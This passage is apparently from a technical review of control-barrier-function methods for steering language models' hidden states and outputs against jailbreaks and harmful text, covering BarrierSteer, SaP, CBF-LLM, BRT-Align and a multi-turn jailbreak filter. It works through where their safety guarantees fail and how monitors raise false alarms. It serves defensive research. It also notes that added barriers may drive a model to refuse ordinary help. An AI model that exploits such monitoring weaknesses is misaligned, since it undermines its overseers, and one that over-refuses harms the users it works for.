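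Smaller steps would solve the problem. With the jump from (1.2, 0) to (0.3, 0.9) divided into ten equal steps, the third step reaches (0.93, 0.27), just inside the disc. The state is still moving inward there, so the update corrects it to about (0.99, 0.29), which is safe. A robot's controller can check more often, but a language model can't, because it has no hidden state between one token and the next.

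A method can still take small steps within a single edit. In *ODESteer*, Zhao et al. (2026) use a barrier function to define a differential equation and move each hidden state along its solution in several steps. Their barrier is the logarithm of the ratio between how common a state is among desirable examples and how common it is among undesirable ones. They report improvements over earlier steering methods of 5.7% on TruthfulQA and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts, which test truthfulness and toxicity, not resistance to jailbreaks. Taking several steps lets the direction change as the barrier's slope changes, but it doesn't reduce the jump between tokens.

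The gap disappears if the boundary is flat. The gradient is then the same everywhere, and the change in b over a movement u is exactly ∇b·u. When BarrierSteer corrects a state, b(hₜ) is negative, so the condition gives

b(h′) = b(hₜ₋₁) + ∇b·u ≥ b(hₜ₋₁) + α|b(hₜ)|

If the previous state was safe, the new one is safe too, however long the jump. With a curved boundary we lose this. For b(h) = h·h − 1 the exact result is

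b(h′) = b(hₜ₋₁) + ∇b(hₜ)·u + ‖u − v‖² − ‖v‖²

The danger comes from the last term, which grows with the square of the jump's length. In the third row it is −1.62, which outweighs all the other terms combined. A learned curve may separate safe states from unsafe ones better than a flat boundary, but the same update then gives a weaker guarantee about where a corrected state will land.

Part of the problem in the third row comes from where BarrierSteer measures the slope. The standard rule uses the value and slope of b at the start of a movement. BarrierSteer measures both at hₜ, where the model's own movement ends, and then applies the result starting from hₜ₋₁. If we use the slope at (1.2, 0) instead, the rule corrects the third jump to about (1.18, 0.9), which is safe.

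That fix doesn't always work. Suppose the safe set is the inside of the disc, so that b(h) = 1 − h·h, and the state jumps sideways from (0.9, 0) to (0.9, 1). At the start the movement is parallel to the boundary, so ∇b·v is zero and the standard rule allows it, but the state ends up well outside the disc. BarrierSteer's version corrects this jump by moving the state to about (0.38, 0.43). Each version works for one kind of curve and fails for the other, and a learned boundary may well curve inward in some places and outward in others.

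Control engineers know this problem from systems that move continuously but have controllers that update only at fixed intervals. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out that satisfying the continuous condition only at those moments is not enough for safety. Their best remedy adds a margin. Translated into the notation used here, with T for the time between updates, the condition at the start of each interval becomes

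db/dt ≥ −(γ/T)b + Tη/2

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and η is the fastest rate at which db/dt could fall during the interval. Over time T, the fall in db/dt can cost at most T²η/2, and the margin adds back exactly that amount. In the sideways jump, T = 1 and η = 2, so the margin is 1. The rule then demands a db/dt of at least 0.98 if γ = 0.1, finds 0, and intervenes.

If the margin is too large, the controller treats many safe states as off limits. In simulations by Breeden and colleagues, including one of a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, an older and larger margin prevented the system from reaching its goal. For a language model, η would have to cover every state that the next token might lead to. Nobody has calculated it for a learned barrier, and a bound that covers the longest jumps might leave hardly any of the safe set usable.

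### A condition made for jumps

For systems that move in discrete steps, there is a version of the condition that compares b before and after:

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) b(current state)

with γ again above 0 and at most 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this definition, and a smaller γ keeps the system further from the boundary. The proof of safety takes one line, as in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025). After k steps b is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, and that can't be negative if the starting value wasn't. The steps can be as long as they like.

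In the third jump, b at the previous state is 0.44. With γ = 0.1, b at the next state must be at least 0.396, and the closest such state to (0.3, 0.9) is about (0.37, 1.12). That state is easy to find because the boundary is a circle. In general, the condition depends on b at a state we haven't chosen yet, and Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) that the condition need not be convex in the control. The fast solvers that handle the continuous condition may then not apply. If b is a neural network, we again have to search step by step.

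Setting γ = 1 leaves only the requirement b(h′) ≥ 0. SaP uses gradient descent to look for an h′ that meets this requirement, but may not find one in 100 steps. BarrierSteer exactly solves a different condition, which doesn't ensure that b(h′) ≥ 0.

There is a cheap compromise. Replace b with its flat approximation at hₜ and apply the ordinary projection formula:

h′ = hₜ − [b(hₜ)/(∇b·∇b)]∇b

This rule ignores the previous state and takes about as much computation as BarrierSteer's update. It moves (0.5, 0) to (1.25, 0) in the first two rows of the table and (0.3, 0.9) to about (0.32, 0.95) in the third, and all three results are safe. One step is enough here because b(h) = h·h − 1 always lies on or above its flat approximation. With b(h) = 1 − h·h, one step moves (2, 0) only to (1.25, 0), which is still unsafe, so we would have to repeat it. Tran and colleagues don't include this rule in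 their comparisons.

Robots also face random disturbances. Cosner and colleagues study systems in which noise arrives after the controller has acted, such as a four-legged robot walking along a narrow path. If the noise has no upper limit, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set, so one can only prove a limit on the probability of leaving within a given number of steps. If b starts at its maximum and keeps, on average, at least 99% of its value at each step, their theorem guarantees only that the chance of leaving within 100 steps is at most 63%.

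BarrierSteer's task is easier in this respect because it edits the hidden state after the model has sampled a token and computed the next state from it. If every edit ended in the safe set, every edited state would be safe, whatever tokens the model had sampled. However, the edit has less influence on the next state. A robot that has been pushed away from a wall starts its next step from the new position, whereas BarrierSteer's edit at layer 20 affects the next state at that layer only by changing which token the model picks.

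Suppose now that each update can miss the discrete condition by up to some amount e. Then

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) b(current state) − e

and if b is at least −e/γ now, it will be at least −e/γ after the next step as well, since (1 − γ)(−e/γ) − e = −e/γ. The system can leave the safe set, but only by a limited amount. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a result of this form for controllers that work with a latent (internal) description of a system, where e is the mismatch between the description and the real system multiplied by the steepness of b. With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, b could fall to −0.5. A similar guarantee for BarrierSteer would require a limit on e, which nobody has established.

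### What Tran and colleagues promise

In an appendix, Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case safety guarantee. Such a guarantee would need a barrier whose safe set matched the safety of the text for every possible prompt and answer. Their training data are finite, and the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce harmful text from a hidden state that looks safe. They also say that one update is not certain to bring the state into the safe set. They claim only that the update moves the state towards the set, and they point to the low attack success rates as evidence that this is enough in practice.

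Tran and colleagues have become more careful in their published claims. In an earlier abstract, listed by the ICLR conference, they called for safety mechanisms "supported by rigorous theoretical guarantees". In the ICML version, they ask for mechanisms that are "theoretically grounded" and add that the guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. That condition covers errors in the boundary but not the third jump, where b is exactly right and the update still leaves an unsafe state in place.

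A positive b is weaker evidence of safety after an edit, because the edited state may be unlike any the barrier was trained on.

### Does the update itself help?

The best test of the update is the earlier comparison on Gemma-2-9B, which used the same barrier to trigger three different edits. BarrierSteer's update stopped every attack, while 18.17% of attacks succeeded when the edit added a fixed vector and 12.50% succeeded when it ablated a fixed direction.

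The same two fixed edits, applied at every token without any detector, gave 19.00% and 13.61%. Restricting them to the states that the barrier flagged made them more effective by only about one percentage point, so timing was not what limited their effect.

The comparison is less conclusive about why the fixed vector and ablation failed. Tran and colleagues added the fixed vector at only one strength, the full difference between the average safe and unsafe states. Adding two or five times that difference might have worked better, but it might also have done more damage. Ablation has no strength to tune. It sets a state's component along the safe-unsafe direction to zero, which doesn't necessarily put the state on the safe side.

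BarrierSteer's update differs from the fixed edits in three ways. It follows the slope of the barrier at the current state, chooses the length of the push for each state, and uses the previous state to decide how much of the latest step to cancel. Only the third depends on treating generation as a trajectory. The simple projection onto the barrier's flat approximation has only the first two, so comparing it with the full update would show whether the control theory contributes anything beyond the choice of direction and length. It would also help to record how often b is positive after an update. If b is usually positive, the finite jumps matter little in practice. If attacks still fail even though b often isn't positive, the barrier's boundary may be stricter than it needs to be, or the edits may work by disrupting the model's answer.

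### Speed

Tran and colleagues timed the methods on Qwen2-1.5B, using one Nvidia H200 chip and handling one prompt at a time. They counted only tokens that needed a correction:

| Method | Milliseconds per corrected token |
|---|---|
| SaP, 100 steps of gradient descent | 190.67 |
| SaP, 1 step | 139.97 |
| BarrierSteer, all constraints solved together | 33.77 |
| BarrierSteer, two most violated constraints | 29.45 |
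| BarrierSteer, constraints merged into one | 2.40 |

The default version of BarrierSteer, in the last row, is 79 times as fast as SaP, but the formula accounts for only part of that difference. Going from 1 step to 100 adds about 51 milliseconds to SaP's time, or roughly half a millisecond per step. The other 139 milliseconds are overhead that remains even when SaP hardly searches, and better code might remove much of it. Without that overhead, 100 steps would still take about 21 times as long as BarrierSteer's update.

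BarrierSteer spends almost all of its 2.40 milliseconds running the barrier networks and computing their gradients. The formula takes 0.14 milliseconds. Making the networks about 30 times larger, from 0.8 to 23.6 million parameters, raised the total only from 1.28 to 2.40 milliseconds.

The number of barriers matters more, at least if the method solves for all of them together. In a separate test with networks of a fixed size, increasing the number of barriers from 4 to 60 raised the time per correction from 25 to 275 milliseconds. So with 60 barriers, solving BarrierSteer's constraints exactly would be slower than SaP was with its 30 facets. When the method merged the barriers first, the time rose from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds.

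Generating all the answers to a set of direct harmful requests took 35.27 seconds without a defence, 39.44 seconds with BarrierSteer (about 12% longer) and 102.05 seconds with SaP (almost three times as long).

SaP adds 16 times as much time as BarrierSteer, although a single SaP correction takes 79 times as long. If corrections accounted for all the added time, SaP would have made about 350 of them and BarrierSteer about 1,740. BarrierSteer probably made fewer, since it also evaluates its networks at tokens that turn out to be safe. These prompts are all harmful, so they should trigger more corrections than ordinary use would. On harmless requests, most of the added time should come from checking each state, and the slow search that takes up most of SaP's time should seldom run.

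## Combining many constraints into one

BarrierSteer's update requires a single barrier function, but a developer will usually want to exclude many kinds of harm. If each kind has its own barrier, the developer can handle a new harm by training one more network, without changing the language model or the existing barriers. During generation, however, each barrier may require a different change to the hidden state, and the method has to choose one.

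BarrierSteer's four default networks don't offer this advantage. They share a training loss that only requires each unsafe state to violate one of them, so none of the four is meant to work alone. The WildGuardMix experiment, however, uses a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, and Tran and colleagues compared three rules for combining them.

### Three rules

The most direct rule keeps every constraint. It looks for the movement u closest to the model's own movement v that satisfies

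∇bₖ(hₜ)·u + αbₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every k

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. With many constraints there is no simple formula for the solution, so a solver has to run at every corrected token. Computing the gradients takes longer than running the solver. In the timing test with 60 barriers, the gradients took 242 of the 275 milliseconds per correction and the solver took about 29. Going from 4 to 60 barriers multiplied the gradient time by 100 but the number of gradients by only 15, so the code may repeat work that a better version could avoid.

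A faster rule keeps only the two most violated constraints, those with the lowest barrier values. An exact formula exists for two constraints, and computing two gradients takes about 1.3 milliseconds however many barriers there are.

The default rule merges all K barriers into one function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h))

κ is a positive number called the smoothing parameter. BarrierSteer then applies its single-barrier update to B. This log-sum-exp merge is common in robotics. For example, *A Closed-Form CLF-CBF Controller for Whole-Body Continuum Soft Robot Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses it to combine the distances between every part of a flexible robot and every obstacle.

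Under all three rules, BarrierSteer edits a state if any individual barrier bₖ is negative, and the rule determines only what the edit is. False alarms can therefore become more common as developers add barriers. If each of 14 barriers wrongly flagged 2% of harmless states, and their errors were independent, a harmless state would have about a 25% chance of triggering an edit. If the errors overlapped completely, the chance would stay at 2%.

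### What the merge guarantees

If B(h) is at least 0, the sum of the exponentials is at most 1. Every term is positive, so each term is at most 1, and exp(−κbₖ) ≤ 1 means that bₖ ≥ 0. A state that satisfies the merged constraint therefore satisfies all the original ones.

The converse fails, but by a limited amount. Let m be the smallest of the K values. The sum is at least exp(−κm), its largest term, and at most K times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ gives

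m − ln(K)/κ ≤ B ≤ m

*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) proves these bounds. The gap is largest, at ln(K)/κ, where all the barriers are equal, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also notes.

The gap can shrink the safe set considerably or even leave it empty. Consider the square |x| ≤ 1.5, |y| ≤ 1.5, with one barrier for each side. At the origin all four barriers equal 1.5, so B = 1.5 − ln(4)/κ. With κ = 10, B is 1.36 at the origin, and the merged safe set is almost the whole square, with its corners rounded off at about (1.43, 1.43). With κ = 1, B is only 0.11 at the origin, and the safe set extends only 0.68 from the origin along each axis. With κ = 0.5, B is negative even at the origin, where it is highest, so the merged safe set is empty. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in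 *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints*, also warn that a small smoothing parameter can make the merged barrier too conservative.

The rounded corners also mean that merging flat constraints gives a curved boundary, so even the linear probes in this experiment produced a curved B.

All three rules require a state to satisfy every constraint. Molnar and Ames's method can also express "or", so that satisfying one constraint is enough. Reversing the signs gives (1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(κbₖ), which approximates the largest barrier value instead of the smallest. Four flat barriers joined this way can describe everything outside a square, which solves the swapped version of the disc example, where linear constraints joined by "and" fail. The approximation now overestimates the barrier value by up to ln(K)/κ, which can make unsafe states count as safe,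 so Molnar and Ames subtract a constant they call a buffer. BarrierSteer doesn't use "or" rules, although they would suit a policy that allows a chemistry answer if it is general or already in every textbook.

### How κ sets the direction

Differentiating B gives

∇B = Σₖ wₖ∇bₖ, where wₖ = exp(−κbₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−κbⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the gradient of B is a weighted average of the barriers' gradients, and the lowest barrier has the largest weight. Suppose two barriers have values −1 (violated) and 3 (satisfied). With κ = 1, the violated barrier has 98% of the weight and B is −1.02. With κ = 0.01, it has 51% of the weight and B is −68.3. With a very small κ, steering therefore follows nearly the plain average of all the gradients, including those of constraints the state already satisfies.

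When κ is large, the direction depends mostly on the lowest barrier, so it can change abruptly when a different barrier becomes the lowest. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) gives the example of a robot among obstacles, where a large smoothing parameter gives an accurate distance to the nearest obstacle but a less smooth gradient.

### Fourteen categories of harm

Tran and colleagues trained each barrier on Qwen2-1.5B's answers to 320 prompts from its own category. They held out another 80 prompts per category for testing, 1,120 in total, and kept α at 1 throughout.

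| Barriers | Rule | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22.77% |
| One at a time (average of 14) | Single-barrier update | 4.74% |
| All 14 | Two most violated | 10.60% |
| All 14 | Quadratic program | 1.82% |
| All 14 | Merge, κ = 0.01 | 0.86% |

The merge outperforms the quadratic program only in the second version of the paper; the first reported a rate of 1.82% for both.

The result for the two most violated constraints is strange. Even the least effective single barrier, the one for toxic language, left only 6.61% of answers harmful. Using all 14 barriers to detect unsafe states, and the worst two to correct them, was less effective than using any one barrier for everything. In the first version of their paper, Tran and colleagues suggest that the rule may miss interactions between overlapping boundaries. The merge had a similar problem at large κ, where it too follows the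 lowest barrier:

| κ | Maximum gap, ln(14)/κ | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 264 | 0.86% |
| 0.03 | 88 | 0.71% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.89% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 1.16% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.61% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.26% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 7.71% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 9.02% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 7.59% |

Tran and colleagues conclude that a small κ is better with many barriers because it takes more of the categories into account.

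### Composition or force?

A small κ affects the direction and also makes B very negative. With 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, B cannot reach zero unless the barriers' values average at least 264. If every barrier equalled 100, all 14 constraints would hold comfortably, but B would be −164. Steering starts only when an individual barrier falls below zero, so a negative B doesn't trigger it. But once steering starts, the update moves the state towards safety by α|B|/‖∇B‖, which can be a very large distance.

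Suppose one barrier is at −1 and the other 13 are at 5, their gradients are mutually perpendicular with length 1, and the model's own movement v is negligible. With α = 1, the quadratic program moves the state a distance of 1. The merge moves it about 1.07 with κ = 1, about 81 with κ = 0.1 and about 970 with κ = 0.01. The last distance is so large because B is about −259 and the update divides by the length of the averaged gradient, which is short because the 14 gradients are perpendicular.

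The merge may therefore have beaten the quadratic program partly by moving the hidden state further. The quadratic program already satisfies every barrier's condition with the smallest possible movement, so a better combination of the same constraints can't easily explain why an approximation did better. A gap of 264 would matter less if the real barriers had much larger values than in this example, but their typical values are probably closer to 1 than to 100. The merge should be most sensitive to κ where κ times a typical barrier value is near 1, and the harmful rate changes most between κ = 0.5 and κ = 2.

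Harder pushes can lower a model's MMLU score, as another experiment in the same paper shows. On Gemma-2-9B, with four barriers trained on HarmBench and α = 0.2, the attack success rate was 0.00% at every κ from 1 to 100. The MMLU score was 71.0% with κ = 100, close to the unsteered model's 71.9%, but 44.3% with κ = 1. Since κ doesn't affect which states trigger an edit, the drop must come from the edits themselves. The gap at κ = 1 was at most ln(4), or about 1.4. In the WildGuardMix experiment, α times the gap was almost a thousand times as large.

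Tran and colleagues measured only harmful answers on WildGuardMix, so a rate of 0.86% could come from a model that refuses sensibly or one that hardly works. This is much less of a concern for the main HarmBench results, which use κ = 100.

One way to test the gap's effect, based on Molnar and Ames's buffer, is to add ln(14)/κ to B, which leaves its gradient unchanged but removes the extra force. At κ = 0.01, however, the result would be close to the average of the 14 barriers, which can be positive even when one constraint is badly violated. At such a small κ, the guarantee that B ≥ 0 implies safety on every constraint depends almost entirely on the gap, and the gap may be so large that no real state has B ≥ 0. Tran and colleagues' theorem about staying in the merged safe set would then apply to a set the model never enters. To separate the effects of direction and force, one could give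 every rule's edits the same length and compare harmful answers, over-refusal and MMLU.

### How distinct are the categories?

The 4.74% for single barriers may be the most surprising figure. Each barrier was trained on one category but tested on prompts from all 14. If harmful answers were spread evenly over the categories, a barrier that eliminated only those in its own category would lower the rate from 22.77% to about 21.1%. The defamation barrier lowered it to 2.95%, removing 87% of all harmful answers, and even the toxic-language barrier removed 71%. Tran and colleagues understate their results when they say that single barriers "slightly reduce" harm outside their own category.

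The barriers may detect something common to all the categories, such as the model complying with a request it should refuse. This would fit the training data if the safe answers in each category are mostly refusals. It also fits with Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction can control refusal across many kinds of request. Alternatively, α = 1 may disrupt most answers once steering begins, whichever barrier triggers it. Running each barrier on harmless prompts about the other 13 subjects would help distinguish these explanations.

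The figures may also be less certain than they look. For ten of the 14 barriers, the harmful rate does not vary across runs. Networks trained from different starting points would rarely leave exactly the same number of harmful answers out of 1,120, so the runs may have reused the same barriers.

If the barriers overlap this much, adding one for a new harm may change little, because the existing ones already cover most of it. The experiment doesn't directly test the effect of adding a barrier. A direct test would combine 13 barriers, measure harm in the missing category, then add the fourteenth and measure again.

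### No common scale or safe region

Apart from a small margin on unsafe states, the training loss constrains only the sign of a barrier's values, not their scale. One barrier might range from −1 to 1 and another from −50 to 50. The second would then often count as the most violated, even when the first gave clearer evidence of harm. This could help explain why following the lowest barriers worked badly. The quadratic program avoids this problem because, as in the single-barrier update, rescaling a barrier doesn't change the allowed movements.

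Molnar and Ames recommend rescaling barriers before merging them, for instance with tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) does this for a robot's obstacles. Tanh would be risky in BarrierSteer, because it is nearly flat far from zero and the update divides by the slope. For a single barrier with value −3, applying tanh would make the update about 34 times as long. Dividing each barrier by its typical size on the training data would be safer.

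Separately trained barriers may also have no safe region in common. If one requires x ≥ 1 and another x ≤ −1, the quadratic program has no solution at any x, which reveals the conflict. The merge still gives a function that the update can use, but that function is highest at x = 0, where both constraints fail. Molnar and Ames prove that the quadratic program has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of the constraints cancels all effect of the control while leaving the condition violated. Exact cancellation is unlikely with only 14 gradients in a space of 1,536 dimensions, but near-cancellation can still make the required push much larger. If two barriers are both at −1 and have gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), each alone needs a push of about 1 when α = 1 and v is zero, while satisfying both takes a push of 10.

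The 14 WildGuardMix barriers probably all allow some of the same hidden states, because refusals should count as safe in every category, but this shared region may contain little else. A barrier for harmful requests about copyright was trained on few examples of ordinary help with cybersecurity or mental health, and nothing in its training ensures that it allows such help. Adding a barrier can shrink the shared region but can't enlarge it. If refusals are what remains, the model will refuse more often with each category of harm that developers add a barrier for.

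## Constraints that look ahead: tokens, answers and conversations

The barriers described so far check one hidden state at a time, but a state that looks harmless can still lead to harm a few tokens or messages later. Several methods therefore try to predict whether harm will follow. Some use hidden states, while others use the text itself or sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from a whole message. The most extensively tested method uses embeddings to monitor entire conversations. It transfers well to new language models but unevenly to new kinds of attack.

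Looking ahead is routine in robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that a robot's safety system may override an action that looks acceptable by itself if it could lead to a collision later. Many guardrails for language models assess only the current step, so they may detect a problem only after the model has committed to it.

### The safety value of a state

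Let l(s) be a score that is negative when the state s is a failure. Reachability analysis replaces it with a value that also covers the future:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives this equation, in which V(s) is the lowest score the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, no choice of actions can prevent a failure.

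The car in the earlier example could change its speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is travelling at 4 metres per second, 5.5 metres from a wall, and that at the start of each second the brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second. With the hardest possible braking:

| Time | Speed | l, the distance to the wall | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| After 1 second | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
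| After 2 seconds | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After 3 seconds | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

We fill in the last column from the bottom. The car would stop in the fourth second, so V in the last row is −0.5. In the row above, V is the smaller of 0.5 and −0.5, and we continue in the same way up to the present. Braking less hard would only make the final distance worse, so the car is already certain to hit the wall from 5.5 metres away. From 7 metres away, V would be 1 and the car could stop in time.

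If V(s) is at least 0, the maximum in the equation is also at least 0, so some action leads to another state with V at least 0. A controller that always takes such an action never leaves the safe region, a property called forward invariance. The distance to the wall doesn't have this property, because it doesn't account for the limits of the brakes.

For a language model, V depends heavily on what counts as an action. A controller that could choose any token could almost always end the answer or turn it into a refusal. V would then be negative only once the model had already written harmful text, so it would give no early warning. If the controller does nothing, V no longer includes a maximum over actions and predicts what the model will write by itself. This version is more useful, but a negative V then means only that harm will follow if nobody intervenes.

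Random sampling adds a complication, because one state can lead to both safe and harmful answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) handles this by replacing the maximum with an average. It builds a tree of possible continuations, gives each ending a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if not, and works backwards:

V(s) = Σ P(next state) V(next state)

V is now the probability of reaching a harmful ending within the tree. If a model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, its most likely answer is safe but V is 0.1. The calculation is exact for the tree, but the tree grows fast. Five possible tokens at each of ten steps give about 9.8 million endings, so a method that runs during generation has to look fewer steps ahead or learn to estimate V.

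### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put the barrier on the text and leave the hidden states alone. The state is the text so far, x, and the action is the next token, t. Before the model picks a token, a filter removes every candidate that fails the discrete-time barrier condition given earlier, which for text becomes:

b(x with t added) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x)

If b is 0.5 now and γ is 0.3, b has to stay at or above 0.35. A token that lowers b to 0.4 passes, but one that lowers it to 0.2 fails, even though the text would still count as acceptable. With γ = 0.8 the limit is 0.1, so both tokens pass.

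CBF-LLM can check this condition exactly because there are finitely many tokens to try. It starts with the most likely token and works down the list until enough tokens have passed, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove that removing the failing tokens and rescaling the rest changes the model's probabilities the least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all filters that never allow a failing token. They don't prove that a passing token always exists, and using a text classifier doesn't guarantee one.

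The 2024 experiment tested control more than safety, since its goal was to make Llama 3 8B write positive text. The barrier was a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of the classifier's scores for "neutral" and "negative". Miyaoka and Inoue report that the method achieved the goal with fewer interventions.

A classifier trained on complete texts may misjudge unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a token-by-token filter might stop at "clumsy". Their 2025 paper therefore adds a version that applies the condition only at the end of each block of several tokens. It collects several blocks that pass and chooses among them, favouring those to which the model assigns higher probability. The text can then become negative briefly and recover, but the model must generate each rejected block in full before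 the filter can discard it.

### A safety value for hidden states

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply reachability to hidden states with a method called BRT-Align, which builds on robotics work such as *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). They train a neural network to estimate V from the newest token's hidden state at layer 20. They make the path predictable by assuming that the model always picks its most likely token, and they keep the state a fixed size by leaving out the influence of earlier positions.

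The score l is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a text classifier developed on tweets. In theory V should assume the best possible correction at each step, but Karnik and Bansal estimate it without any corrections.

They train it in two ways. The recursive version sets V equal to l at the last token and works backwards:

V(hₜ) = (1 − δ) l(hₜ) + δ min{l(hₜ), V(hₜ₊₁)}

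The number δ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly a later failure affects earlier states. For example, an answer with scores 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 is offensive at the third token. With δ = 0.9, the four values are about −0.10, −0.15, −0.20 and 0.10, so the warning comes at the first token. With δ = 0.5, they are about 0.23, 0.05, −0.20 and 0.10, so the warning comes only at the third token, when the text is already offensive.

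The simpler version gives every state in the answer the score of the finished text. In this example every state gets 0.1, so this version misses the offensive passage. SaP and BarrierSteer use the same kind of label, so they also learn to predict the label of the finished text, although Karnik and Bansal say that existing control methods often react only after a model has written unsafe text.

As a monitor on Llama2-7b, the recursive version caught 98.5% of offensive answers and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. The simpler version caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%. About 14% of this model's answers to BeaverTails prompts were offensive. At that rate, roughly three in five of the recursive version's alarms would be false, compared with roughly half of the simpler version's.

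In the same test, SaP flagged nearly every answer, offensive or not, although its accuracy on Llama2-7B was 91% in its own paper. This may be partly because SaP learned to detect harm, and a politely written guide to fraud is harmful without being offensive. False alarms can also add up over the tokens of an answer, as they can over several barriers. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each token will raise an alarm on over 99% of harmless 100-token answers.

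The recursive version raised its first correct alarm earlier than the simpler one, at about token 8 compared with token 14 on Qwen2-1.5B. On gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 12 and 29. An early alarm is useful only if false alarms are rare, because a monitor that flagged everything at the first token would score best on this measure.

When V falls below a threshold, BRT-Align samples random changes to the hidden state, up to a maximum length, and applies the one with the highest V. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had led to offensive answers. The share of answers that were inoffensive after steering was:

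| Model | SaP | BRT-Align, simpler version | BRT-Align, recursive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The recursive version models the path through the answer, while the simpler one uses only the end of the answer. This difference mattered a lot on Falcon-7B, somewhat on gpt-oss-20b and hardly at all on the other three models.

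These results show that BRT-Align is good at changing offensive answers, but they are weaker evidence that it finds a safe direction. The same classifier provided the training scores and judged the results. The test also includes only prompts with offensive answers, so any large enough disturbance might help. On BeaverTails, between 86% and 98% of each model's ordinary answers were inoffensive, so a disturbed answer could easily end up inoffensive too. Comparing BRT-Align with random changes of the same size would show how much V contributes.

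This comparison is especially important because the search is random. In 4,096 dimensions, if V is roughly linear nearby, the best of 1,000 random changes raises it by only about 5% as much as a change of the same length along the slope. The rest of the movement is in directions that don't raise V, and it can alter the text without making it safer. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, which was 0.47 on Qwen2-1.5B with the recursive version and 0.56 with SaP. One steered answer that they print as a success includes a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

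The search is fast because it needs no gradients. On average, generation with the recursive version took about half as long as with SaP on Qwen2-1.5B, but only a tenth less time on gpt-oss-20b. Karnik and Bansal tested the method on offensive language but not against adaptive attacks, and they list jailbreaks and other kinds of harm as future work.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* also works on hidden states, but it models how they change from layer to layer instead of from token to token. A predictive guardrail published by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI uses reinforcement learning to train a monitor together with a fallback policy, which takes over when the monitor raises an alarm.

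### A barrier for whole conversations

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *One Turn Too Late* that even commercial models with advanced guardrails remain vulnerable to attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages, as ActorAttack does. Their defence works on text and looks for the earliest turn at which the reply would complete something harmful.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat the conversation as the moving system. One step is one turn, meaning a user's message and the model's reply. A public sentence-embedding model turns message k into a vector uₖ and the reply into a vector zₖ, each with 768 numbers. Two small neural networks, f and g, then describe how the conversation develops:

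xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

predicted zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ)

The state xₖ is another vector of 768 numbers, initially all zero, that summarises the conversation. It is not a hidden state of the language model, so the method also works with commercial models whose internals are inaccessible. During training, f and g learn to predict the real replies. After that, the state depends only on the user's messages, so the barrier makes the same decisions for any two language models that receive the same messages, however differently they reply.

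A third network predicts the score that a judge, GPT-4o, would give the next reply. The scores run from 1 to 5, and only 5 counts as a successful jailbreak. With the sign reversed to match the other barriers, the function is

b(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = (highest probability among scores 1 to 4) − (probability of score 5)

If b is at or below a threshold η, the filter blocks the message before it reaches the model. Suppose the five probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3. Then b = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the filter blocks the message, although the predicted chance of a safe reply is 70%. Splitting "safe" into four scores makes the filter stricter than a simple majority rule.

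### The invariance condition and the training loss

Blocking each dangerous message may come too late if an earlier turn has already put the conversation in a vulnerable state. Hu and colleagues therefore define the barrier value of a conversation by its worst possible next message:

B(x) = min over plausible messages u of b(x, u)

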